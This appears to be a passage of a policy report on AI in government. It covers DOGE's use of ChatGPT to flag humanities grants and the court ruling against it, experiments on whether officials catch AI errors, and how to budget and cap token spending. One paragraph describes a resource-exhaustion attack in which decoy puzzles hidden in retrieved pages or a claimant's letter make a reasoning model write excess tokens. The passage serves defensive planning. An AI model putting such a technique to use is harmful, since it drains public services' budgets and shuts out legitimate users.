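The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* quotes the question Fox and Cavanaugh put to ChatGPT: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin its answer with yes or no and explain it in under 120 characters (about 20 words). They did not define DEI for it. According to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*, DOGE staff acknowledged flagging grants without examining any applications or underlying materials, so the text that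 followed the question was presumably a short description of each project.

This process labelled *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, as DEI. DOGE also cancelled funding for Holocaust education at Seton Hall University and for a book about HIV in prisons. Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they had also targeted grants they thought were adding to the national debt, so a project could still have lost its funding if ChatGPT had answered "no".

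DOGE put the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, on the termination letters. The grant holders received no warning. An audit record with a field for the approver would have listed McDonald for all 1,400 grants, which would have been misleading.

### Reconstructing the decision in court

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several writers and scholars sued in May 2025. They argued, among other things, that DOGE had ended the grants en masse without considering any of them individually.

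The plaintiffs took months to find out how the decisions had been made. The government's first record of the process contained only 23 documents from the NEH, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in December 2025 that the record was incomplete. The missing items included the shared spreadsheet central to the review, which people in several agencies could edit. The government handed over about 3,700 documents in January 2026, and the judge then ordered it to produce another 96 that it had withheld. The disputed records included text messages on the personal phone of the NEH's assistant chair, which no official audit log would have captured.

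The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned those responsible under oath. The transcripts published by ACLS date from January 2026, nine months after the letters went out. With a proper audit trail, a public body should be able to answer the same questions in an afternoon.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

1. **Freedom of speech.** The government had violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints it associated with them.
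2. **Equal protection.** It had sorted projects by characteristics such as race, sex and religion without a legitimate reason, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
3. **Authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power to end NEH grants, and the undisputed evidence showed that DOGE, not McDonald or anyone else at the NEH, had ended them.

The government had defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's priorities and reduce discretionary spending. It also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that McMahon rejected the latter argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She was clearly right, because otherwise an agency could escape constitutional limits by having a model do the sorting.

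### The position in late 2026

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from giving the money to anyone else, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. She had concluded in an earlier ruling that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, could order payment. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. According to ACLS, the scholarly associations have separately appealed over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

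Other courts have reached different conclusions about the same presidential orders. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, leaving in place an injunction protecting grants that the administration had ended under its DEI orders. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) contrasts this with another appeals court's decision to lift an injunction against those orders. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the disagreement remains. *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that on 3 December a third appeals court, the First Circuit, refused to suspend a judgment that effectively bars the administration from ending awarded grants solely because the president's priorities have changed.

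According to Legal 500, a grant holder in the western states covered by *Thakur* can ask an ordinary federal court to block a termination if she alleges viewpoint discrimination, but has to go to the Court of Federal Claims if her complaint is essentially about a broken agreement. So a scholar who lost a grant only because a model misread the project summary might have a harder time getting it restored than one the government targeted for her opinions.

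### Which controls would have changed the result

Full source text would have helped the VA. The model would probably have identified the ceiling lifts, and it would have had the later pages, where a contract explains what the work is for. Full text would have made little difference for the internet connections, because the model already had the information on what that contract provided. At the NEH, full text might even have made the results worse, because the question was whether the project related to DEI "at all", and a 40-page application is more likely than a two-line summary to mention diversity somewhere.

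The prompt needed a better criterion for the internet connections. The VA could have asked whether a hospital could operate safely for a month without the service, and supplied a list of legally required contracts. It could then have tested the prompt on 200 contracts that its purchasing staff had sorted, counting both wrong flags and missed ones. A definition of DEI might have kept the anthology off the NEH list, but it would also have put in writing which viewpoints the government wanted to stop funding, and that would probably not have helped the government's defence.

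Both tools already produced a reason for each case. The reason for the ceiling lifts made it explicit that the model had no evidence about the contract, so anyone who read it should have noticed the problem. CBS News reported that DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to help come up with rationales for ending grants. Reasons generated by a model are a poor record of why an official acted. It would be more useful to require the approver to write the reason and cite the page of the contract or application that supports it.

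A reviewer who knew the subject would probably have done the most good at the VA. A nurse, for example, would recognise a ceiling lift immediately. Lavingia argued that the deadline made manual review impossible, and that may be true of all 76,000 contracts. But reviewing 2,000 flagged contracts for half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a month, in a department with nearly 500,000 employees. The reviewers would have needed the power to remove a contract from the list and enough time to use it, and they might still have missed some errors.

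Adding notice and a chance to reply to that review would have taken little effort. The company that maintains the lifts could have explained what they are for, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate, so somebody independent would still have to judge its reply. For the humanities grants, a reply might have rescued a project that ChatGPT had misunderstood, but not one that DOGE had understood and objected to. Notice would mainly have given those grant holders time to go to court before their funding stopped.

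Many of the faults in the two reviews had little to do with the quality of the model:

| Fault | Would a more accurate model have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Contracts wrongly valued at $34 million | Mostly, though a public database was the better source |
| Ceiling lifts flagged | Partly, but it also needed the rest of the contract |
| Internet service flagged | Partly, but the criterion was vague |
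| Anthology labelled as DEI | Unclear, because nobody had defined DEI |
| Grants ended because of their viewpoint | No |
| Grants ended by people without the authority | No |

The First Amendment violation would have been just as serious with a perfect classifier, which would only have found the disfavoured viewpoints more reliably. The NEH's plan most needed review by a lawyer, who could have asked before any letters went out whether the government may select grants for cancellation this way and whether DOGE may end them.

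The NEH could have set up its software to send a termination letter only from the chairman's own account, after he had opened the file and entered a reason. DOGE could not then have added his signature for him. But McDonald, the chairman, was taking direction from Fox and Cavanaugh, and he might well have approved all 1,400 terminations himself if they had told him to.

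## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors: experiments with officials

An approval gate does little good if the reviewer approves everything. To test for this, researchers give people wrong or biased advice and count how often they follow it. Most participants have been students or members of the public, but a few recent experiments used caseworkers and benefit officials.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

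The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant would perform for an employer or lender.

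They then trained models to predict this performance. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they picked performed well.

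Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

The overseers didn't follow either model much. According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, they took the AI's advice in 55% of cases, when a coin flip would have matched it half the time. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) describes them as having "largely ignored AI advice". But a small influence adds up if it always favours the same group. If a model always recommends the man and reviewers choose him 55% of the time instead of 50%, men get 50 extra jobs for every 1,000 decisions. No single reviewer would notice this, so an office has to look for it in the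 totals.

Gaudeul and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. That advantage is probably exaggerated, since the models were trained on data from the same 528 applicants the professionals were judging.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about public officials. The participants worked for private companies, the models produced grades rather than fluent text, and there was no case file to check. An official who has to give a claimant reasons might take more care. But the 13 participants interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. An official whose agency wants to cut spending, as in the 2025 cancellations, may feel the same pressure.

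### How much people trust the machine

Earlier experiments on public-sector decisions, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, also found no general tendency to defer to machines. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They followed an algorithm's prediction about as often as a human expert's. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers who behaved this way would correct some errors but let through those that match a prejudice, so an office's overall detection rate could look respectable while one group of claimants got little protection.

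Reliance on AI advice varied widely in other experiments. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But in a University of Washington hiring experiment, people's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Training or selection may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

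These results differ so much that an office can't assume a detection rate from someone else's experiment applies to its own staff.

### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

The experiment closest to the housing-benefit office tested caseworkers on food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. The researchers showed 94 of them a chatbot's suggestion beside every question and controlled which suggestions were wrong.

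Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the answers right. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers averaged 76%. The effect of wrong suggestions is clearest from the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
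| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The results on the easy questions are the most worrying. Three-quarters of the caseworkers could answer these questions without help, but fewer than a third answered them correctly after reading a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The table also shows how accurate a chatbot must be to be worth using. On the hard questions, a chatbot that was right a fifth of the time would still have been better than none. On the easy ones, it would have had to be right about 81% of the time to match the 75% accuracy achieved without a chatbot, because 0.81 × 85% + 0.19 × 30% is roughly 75%. An office could therefore gain a lot from suggestions on unfamiliar rules but lose accuracy on the routine questions its staff already handle well.

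The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They also rejected many correct suggestions, and even with a perfect chatbot they got 35% of the hard questions wrong.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%. However, a wrong suggestion can halve a caseworker's accuracy, which the average does not show.

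Caseworkers at work might do better than those in the experiment, who were asked not to look anything up. They might also do worse, because they have to answer phones and clear queues. The caseworkers in the experiment also advise applicants, whereas government officials decide the claims and know the programme better.

In a Colorado trial reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight government adjudicators of unemployment benefits wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers in old cases, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. The model saved an average of four seconds per case, which could easily be due to chance. It sped up cases that were already quick, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the saved time editing its draft. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved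 AI saw no clear difference overall.

All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and their opinions alone would have given the state a good case for buying it. The trial did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch them. But the adjudicators' unaided work in the trial was better than the questionnaires the state had originally sent in the same cases, perhaps because they knew they were being studied or had no backlog to clear. Experiments may therefore overestimate how carefully people review in their normal work.

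### The arithmetic of an approval gate

Suppose a model writes N drafts, a share e of them contain an error, and reviewers catch a share d of those errors. The number of errors that reach the public is:

N × e × (1 − d)

If 10% of 10,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers catch half of those errors, 500 would get through (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.50). If the reviewers did only as well as the caseworkers in Gosciak's study, who reached the right answer 18.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion, 815 would get through.

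Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 2% of the 9,000 correct drafts, they add 180 errors, which brings the total in the first example to 680. An office that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate the approval gate's value.

Now suppose the supplier improves the model. Each review takes ten minutes and costs the office £25 an hour, so 10,000 reviews take 1,667 hours and cost about £41,700 however good the drafts are. The detection rates below are invented to show what happens if attention falls along with the error rate:

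| Error rate | Detection | Errors caught | Errors reaching the public | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 500 | £83 |
| 2% | 30% | 60 | 140 | £694 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5 | 45 | £8,333 |

The last row is much better for the public, but almost all of the improvement comes from the model. The office still pays the same amount for an approval gate that now catches five errors.

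### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Reviewers can be expected to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. A caseworker who reviews 20 drafts a day and misses nothing finds two bad ones a day at a 10% error rate, but only one every two weeks at 0.5%. She learns that approving is right and careful reading a waste of time in nearly every case. Psychologists have found the same problem in people who search X-ray images for weapons, and call it the low-prevalence effect.

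Gosciak and colleagues did not find this pattern. Their caseworkers followed good and bad chatbots about equally often, and the rate did not change noticeably during the session, although caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more in the past were slightly more likely to agree with it again. But the caseworkers answered only 45 questions in one sitting, so the experiment can't show what happens after six months of nearly perfect drafts.

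Software agents create a similar problem when they ask permission for each step. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. Judging them would require knowing how many requests they should have refused and how many of those they did refuse.

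The housing office can at least avoid training its staff to approve requests out of habit. If its assistant asked for permission to open the letter, search the rules, read the file and save a draft, a caseworker would approve four trivial requests before reaching the one that changes a tenant's benefit. Ordinary access controls can handle those four, so the approval gate should appear only for the benefit change and show the old figure, the new figure and the evidence.

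### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have the caseworker record her own decision before the software shows her the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It works because she can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. If the two answers differ, the office also knows to check the case again.

However, the caseworker has to do the whole job herself, so the model saves little or no time. The method makes sense for stopping somebody's benefit but not for confirming a change of phone number. An office could also use it on a random 5% of cases to check whether its staff can still decide without help.

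In a milder version, the software lays out evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this "evaluative" approach on people reporting illegal online content, who had to choose the legal provision that applied. When the AI was wrong, people using this approach chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people given a recommendation with a conventional explanation. That is a large gain, but choosing a legal provision is a narrower task than deciding a benefit claim.

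### Showing the source passages

An explanation that merely sounds convincing can make matters worse. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A quotation from the tenant's payslip makes the answer easy to check in this way, but a paragraph justifying the model's conclusion that she is eligible often doesn't.

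The best evidence for showing reviewers the source passages comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can rule for the company by default, after staff have checked more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement met and shows the passages behind each recommendation. Software first discards any quotation that does not appear in the case file.

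In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 25.9% faster. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. The biggest gains came on requirements where students had to search many pages for a date or an amount.

Every student with the assistant saw the quotations, so the trial can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of citations separately, for claims about data. Citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and wrong ones less accurate, which is what a reviewer needs. But participants only rated how accurate the claims seemed, and did not decide claimants' cases.

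Asking reviewers to do their own research may be less useful. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who consulted more outside pages were not clearly better at correcting a chatbot's wrong answer, and those who trusted the chatbot more did worse.

Citations also don't help reviewers notice what the model left out, like the page about the disabled son in the earlier example. Students who used the court assistant caught 63% of the defects concerning debtors' addresses, compared with 68% for those without it, which hints at this problem, although the difference is only about one case. The office could list the documents that the model did not cite, so that the caseworker knows where to look for omissions.

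### Time, planted errors and the power to refuse

The more useful comparison in the court study is between the court's attorneys and students working without AI. The attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without AI had up to ten minutes and a checklist, and they rejected 73% of cases with such defects. Students with the AI assistant rejected 82%.

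The gap between 0% and 73% does not isolate the effect of extra time, because the cases and the people differed and the students knew they were in a study. But it is far larger than the gap between 73% and 82%, so a court that bought the assistant and kept the four-minute reviews might miss most of the possible improvement.

An office can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers have enough time. It could add 100 drafts with known mistakes to the 10,000 real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 55, the true detection rate is probably between 45% and 65%. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into luggage scans. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works in benefit offices. The software must block the planted drafts from reaching tenants.

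Bruno Bossola, the technology chief of the software security company Meterian, suggests a more realistic drill. The office gives whoever covers for the usual reviewer a plausible summary with something missing, and watches whether that person can find the original record and stop the process. If checking takes longer than the staff can spare, he would narrow what the AI does. Bossola works for a security vendor and his proposal is untested, but it would reveal problems that a count of caught errors can't, such as a deputy who has no access to the file.

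Bossola also argues that the authority to delay a decision means nothing if managers judge staff only on speed. None of these experiments measured what happens when reviewers gain the power to refuse, but a high detection rate is useless if they lack that power. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An office could start by letting reviewers send a draft back without explanation but requiring a short written reason for approving a refusal of benefit, so that agreeing is no longer the easiest option.

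### Matching review to harm

The last column of the cost table gives a rough rule for where to spend reviewers' time. With a 2% error rate and 30% detection, the office pays £694 for each error it catches. That is worth paying to catch a wrongful refusal that leaves a tenant £2,400 in arrears, but not to catch a wrong date in an acknowledgement letter, which software could check anyway.

In the last row, catching an error costs £8,333, so the gate appears to cost more than it saves even for refusals, but the £2,400 figure leaves out the cost of losing a home. The manager could also make the gate more effective, for example by having caseworkers make their own judgement first in cases that would stop a payment and check only a random sample of the harmless letters.

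The Joint Research Centre's researchers recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, because testing the model alone would miss the reviewers' biases. The office could compare how often caseworkers override the model for different groups of claimants and check a sample of files where the rates differ.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 40 such policies and argued that people are unable to do the oversight they require. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer. In remarks quoted by Hindi (2025), Green said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

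The food-stamps experiment supports his main point, because trained caseworkers missed most of the errors they were shown. By his argument, Canada's rule that a person must decide high-impact cases could backfire if a department treats that person's signature as a reason to accept a less accurate model.

The court study is the best evidence that people can improve on a machine's output. Students using the assistant were at least slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the researchers could not rule out chance. So people can help, provided the task is checkable and they have time to check it. The court's record also shows that removing the assistant would not eliminate errors.

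Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency could go ahead. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a similar case for the EU. It describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked, so an agency can't assume its reviewers will improve with practice.

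Such tests take money and staff time. Colorado's trial occupied eight adjudicators for at least five weeks, along with six quality reviewers, in an agency that already had a backlog. But a smaller test would be enough to show that an approval gate fails badly. The housing office could give ten caseworkers 40 old cases each, ten of them with wrong drafts, and allow the same time per case as on a normal day. It should decide beforehand what result would rule the system out. If the caseworkers approved, say, 60 of the 100 wrong drafts, the office could keep the model for finding documents and have people write the refusals themselves.

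## Token and cost limits: the bill for a public assistant

An office can forecast its reviewers' hours fairly well because each review takes a similar amount of time. The model's bill is usually smaller but much harder to forecast, because it depends on how much text the model reads and writes. In May 2026 the US Army offered its staff unlimited use of a language-model service, and by mid-June the Army had run out of tokens.

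### The Army's "unlimited" tokens

The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace runs on Ask Sage, a platform that gives staff access to models from several companies. The Army launched the workspace in May 2025 with a free 30-day trial and a five-year contract worth up to $49 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 19,000 people joined in less than 45 days. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told DefenseScoop the same year that "this is expensive stuff to do" and that the Army was tightening its rules on what staff could use AI for.

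The offer of unlimited tokens came a year later. International Business Times' *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* quotes an internal email about the exhausted token pool and the return of limits. Employees had started with monthly allowances of at least 200,000 tokens, but the system automatically gave more to anyone who ran out. Staff who rarely used the service got reminders to use it more.

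The shared pool reportedly held 100 million tokens for the year. That equals 500 monthly allowances, enough for about 42 people for a year. It would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at the list prices for a leading model, which seems far too little for an army. The figure may cover only one of several packs, since TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* describes it as the contents of "an annual enterprise pack". The Army did not respond to requests for comment, so the pool's true size and dollar cost remain unknown.

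Few public bodies publish what their AI tools cost to run. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, or about half a penny per response. Horton (2025) adds that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which at £25 an hour would have cost £550, more than twice as much as the model. DSIT's *Redbox*, the official record of an assistant for British civil servants, gives 2,000 users in February 2025 and growth of about 150 a week, but no running costs or spending caps. The team behind Redbox closed it that December, according to Dennen's *From Redbox to DBT Assist*.

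### What one request costs

Suppliers set separate prices for input and output, usually per million tokens:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Venice's *Modèles de texte*, a reseller's price list, gives $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the housing office, a single request with the tenant's letter, the rules and her case file came to 6,400 input tokens. With a 500-token reply, the request costs $0.064 for input and $0.025 for output, or about 9 cents in total. Novita AI, a hosting company, charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. At those prices, the same request would cost about a tenth of a cent.

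Most of the housing office's cost is for input, whereas a chatbot that answers short questions costs more for output. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives the example of a request with 85 input tokens and 340 output tokens on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The request costs $0.0016, nearly all of it for output. If 600 people each asked ten such questions a month, the monthly bill would be less than $10.

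### Why agents cost more

An agent costs more because the software re-sends the whole history at each step, and every tool call and result makes that history longer. If a task starts with *S* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, then *n* steps read:

*n* × *S* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose the housing assistant starts with 4,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000, of which the model writes 300. The model reads 4,000 tokens at the first step, 5,000 at the second and 23,000 at the twentieth. Over the 20 steps it reads 270,000 tokens, although the history is only 23,000 tokens long, because it rereads the earlier text at each step. Doubling the steps to 40 would raise the total to 940,000, about three and a half times as much.

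Caching removes most of this cost. The supplier stores its processed version of the text the model has already read and charges less for using it again. For Fable 5.1, Venice lists $12.50 per million tokens to store text and $0.25 to reuse it. The agent stores each of its 23,000 tokens once and reuses stored text for the other 247,000:

| 20-step task | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
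| Input without caching | $2.70 | $0.038 |
| Input with caching | $0.35 | $0.010 |
| Output (6,000 tokens) | $0.30 | $0.002 |
| Total with caching | $0.65 | $0.012 |

Caching saves money only if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. If a programmer puts the current time at the top of the system prompt, the office pays to process everything again at every step. Suppliers also delete stored text, often within minutes, so a task that waits overnight for a caseworker's approval will probably lose its cache. Storing text costs 25% more than ordinary input, so caching a letter that the model reads only once wastes money.

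### Loops, long documents and attacks

Unbounded consumption, sixth on OWASP's 2026 list, happens when nothing limits how much work a system does. It often starts by accident. For example, the housing assistant might try to open a locked case file, get an error and keep trying. After 200 steps, ten times as many as the normal task takes, it would have read 20.7 million tokens, or 77 times the normal input. That would cost $207 without caching and about $8 with it. Similarly, if a tenant attaches 300 pages, or roughly 150,000 tokens, and the agent rereads them at each of 20 steps, they add 3 million tokens, or $30 without caching.

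Managers can cause the problem too. According to International Business Times' *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*, Meta staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal ranking listed the heaviest users. Some employees reportedly left agents running for hours to increase their usage. Suhy (2026), in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, sees the same mistake in the Army's reminders to light users, which treated consumption as a measure of success even though the department was paying for a fixed supply.

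An attacker can also run up the bill. If a public chatbot has no limits and each request costs 9 cents, a program that sends 10,000 requests an hour costs the office $21,600 a day. An attacker can need fewer requests if each one costs more. In experiments, researchers have hidden decoy puzzles in pages that a reasoning model retrieves. The model works through the puzzle, writing many times more tokens than it needs, and then answers the user's question normally. The user notices only a delay. A claimant's letter could contain such a puzzle, and a filter that looks for instructions might not recognise it.

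A total spending cap protects the budget from these attacks, but an attacker who uses up the day's allowance by 9 a.m. shuts everyone else out for the rest of the day. The office therefore needs limits on individual users as well as on the whole system.

### Setting the limits

Suppose the housing office processes 2,000 letters a month with Fable 5.1, at 65 cents each. Its normal bill is $1,300 a month, or about $62 per working day. It might start with these limits and adjust them after a month of real use:

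| Limit | Setting | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input per request | 50,000 tokens | Sends very long attachments to a person |
| Output per request | 1,500 tokens, including hidden reasoning | Stops decoy puzzles and runaway answers |
| Steps per letter | 30 | Ends loops |
| Each caseworker, per day | $20 | Keeps one account from using up the budget |
| Whole application, per day | $180 | Limits attacks that use many accounts |
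| Alarm | Spending at twice the planned rate | Gives managers time to find the cause |

The step limit caps the input cost of the locked file at $5.55 instead of $207. The daily limit is about three times normal spending, so a busy Monday shouldn't reach it.

Ordinary software should enforce these limits before it sends each request. It can count the input tokens exactly, and the output limit sets the answer's maximum cost. For the tenant's letter, the maximum total is $0.064 + $0.075, or about 14 cents. The software sets that amount aside and returns whatever isn't spent. If it only checked the balance, 50 such requests arriving together could all pass the check with $1 left and spend about $7.

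A budget alarm needs a cut-off as well, because many cloud budget tools only send an email, which may go unread over a weekend. Darapaneni and colleagues list "budget and breaker" as one function of AI governance. According to ExecutiveBiz, Garciga said that most of the Army's cloud suppliers had installed "hard stops" against gross overspending. The Army also needed an earlier warning. Suhy estimates that it used a year's tokens in about six weeks. At a steady rate, that would have consumed 17% of the pool in the first week, when the plan allowed for 2%.

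France publishes the usage limits for Albert API, a shared service through which government developers use language models. Albert API's *Introduction* describes separate quotas for experiments and live services. This separation helps keep a faulty test program from using up the allowance of a service that citizens rely on. For one embedding model, experimenters can make 500 requests a minute and 50,000 a day, with no limit on tokens, so a program running at full speed would reach the daily limit after 100 minutes. According to Albert API's *Usage & facturation*, developers can look up the tokens, cost and estimated carbon emissions of each call. The service says it keeps no record of the conversations themselves, which suggests that an office can monitor spending without making another copy of its claimants' data.

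Another way to save money is to send easy work to a cheaper model. Suhy calls this the biggest available cost saving. If the housing office sent 80% of 10,000 single requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash and the rest to Fable 5.1, the bill would fall from about $890 to $186. But some hard questions look easy, like the one about the winter fuel payment that GOV.UK Chat got wrong. It is safer to route by task, so that the cheap model extracts the number of hours from a letter and the stronger one drafts the explanation of the rules. The office has to test both models. US federal agencies have fewer cheap models to choose from because restrictions on foreign technology rule out many of them.

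### Annual budgets and expiring discounts

A company that overspends on AI can take the money from its profits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Uber had used its whole AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. A US federal agency has less freedom, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, and anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks it can be prosecuted. For an agency, a contract that charges per token with no ceiling is therefore a legal risk as well as a financial one.

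The Army's prepaid pool met this standard because spending from it stopped when the tokens ran out. The Army renewed access at the restored limits, but officials didn't know whether they could refill the pool after 1 October, when the next federal financial year began.

Many agencies have also based their plans on temporary prices. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the US government, launched a platform called USAi to let agencies try different models for free. Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported in April that free access would end, and FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* gives the new price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". Agencies had some warning, since MeriTalk reports that GSA's budget document for 2027 had announced a plan to recover its costs.

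Suppliers' introductory deals, some for as little as $1, are also ending. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, expects this to slow federal use of AI over the next eight to ten months. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that he also said daily token caps, already common in companies, were reaching the government. Zee News' *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies* reports that the consultancy McKinsey advises agencies to budget at the full commercial price from the start.

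In September 2026 GSA announced a deal that gives governments half off OpenAI's token prices, with no minimum order, so an agency that makes little use of the models has a small bill. The discount doesn't limit heavy use, and GSA's buying guidance advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. Justin Herman of the AI company Cognition favors fixed-price contracts tied to results, because contracts based on consumption tend to increase it. A fixed price, such as the $4.3 million a year Massachusetts pays for ChatGPT, makes the bill predictable. But it also gives the supplier a reason to save money by using a weaker model, so the contract has to specify the quality of the answers.

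### When the cap is reached

The Army's limits were the same for someone tidying a slide deck and an engineer analysing a weapon design. Suhy, whose company is a government contractor, proposes limits for each type of task and a reserve that can't be used for routine work. The housing office could keep a fifth of its monthly budget for urgent letters, such as those from tenants facing eviction, and delay requests to reword emails.

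Equal limits on a public chatbot can still be unfair. People who write in a second language may need five attempts where others need one, so a cap of ten questions a day affects them more. If the software identifies users by their internet connection, everyone in a library or a homeless hostel may share one allowance. A daily cap for the whole service mostly shuts out people who can ask only in the evening. Switching to a cheaper model near the cap keeps the service open, but two tenants with the same question may get answers of different quality. The office should at least test the cheaper model to the same standard and record which model answered.

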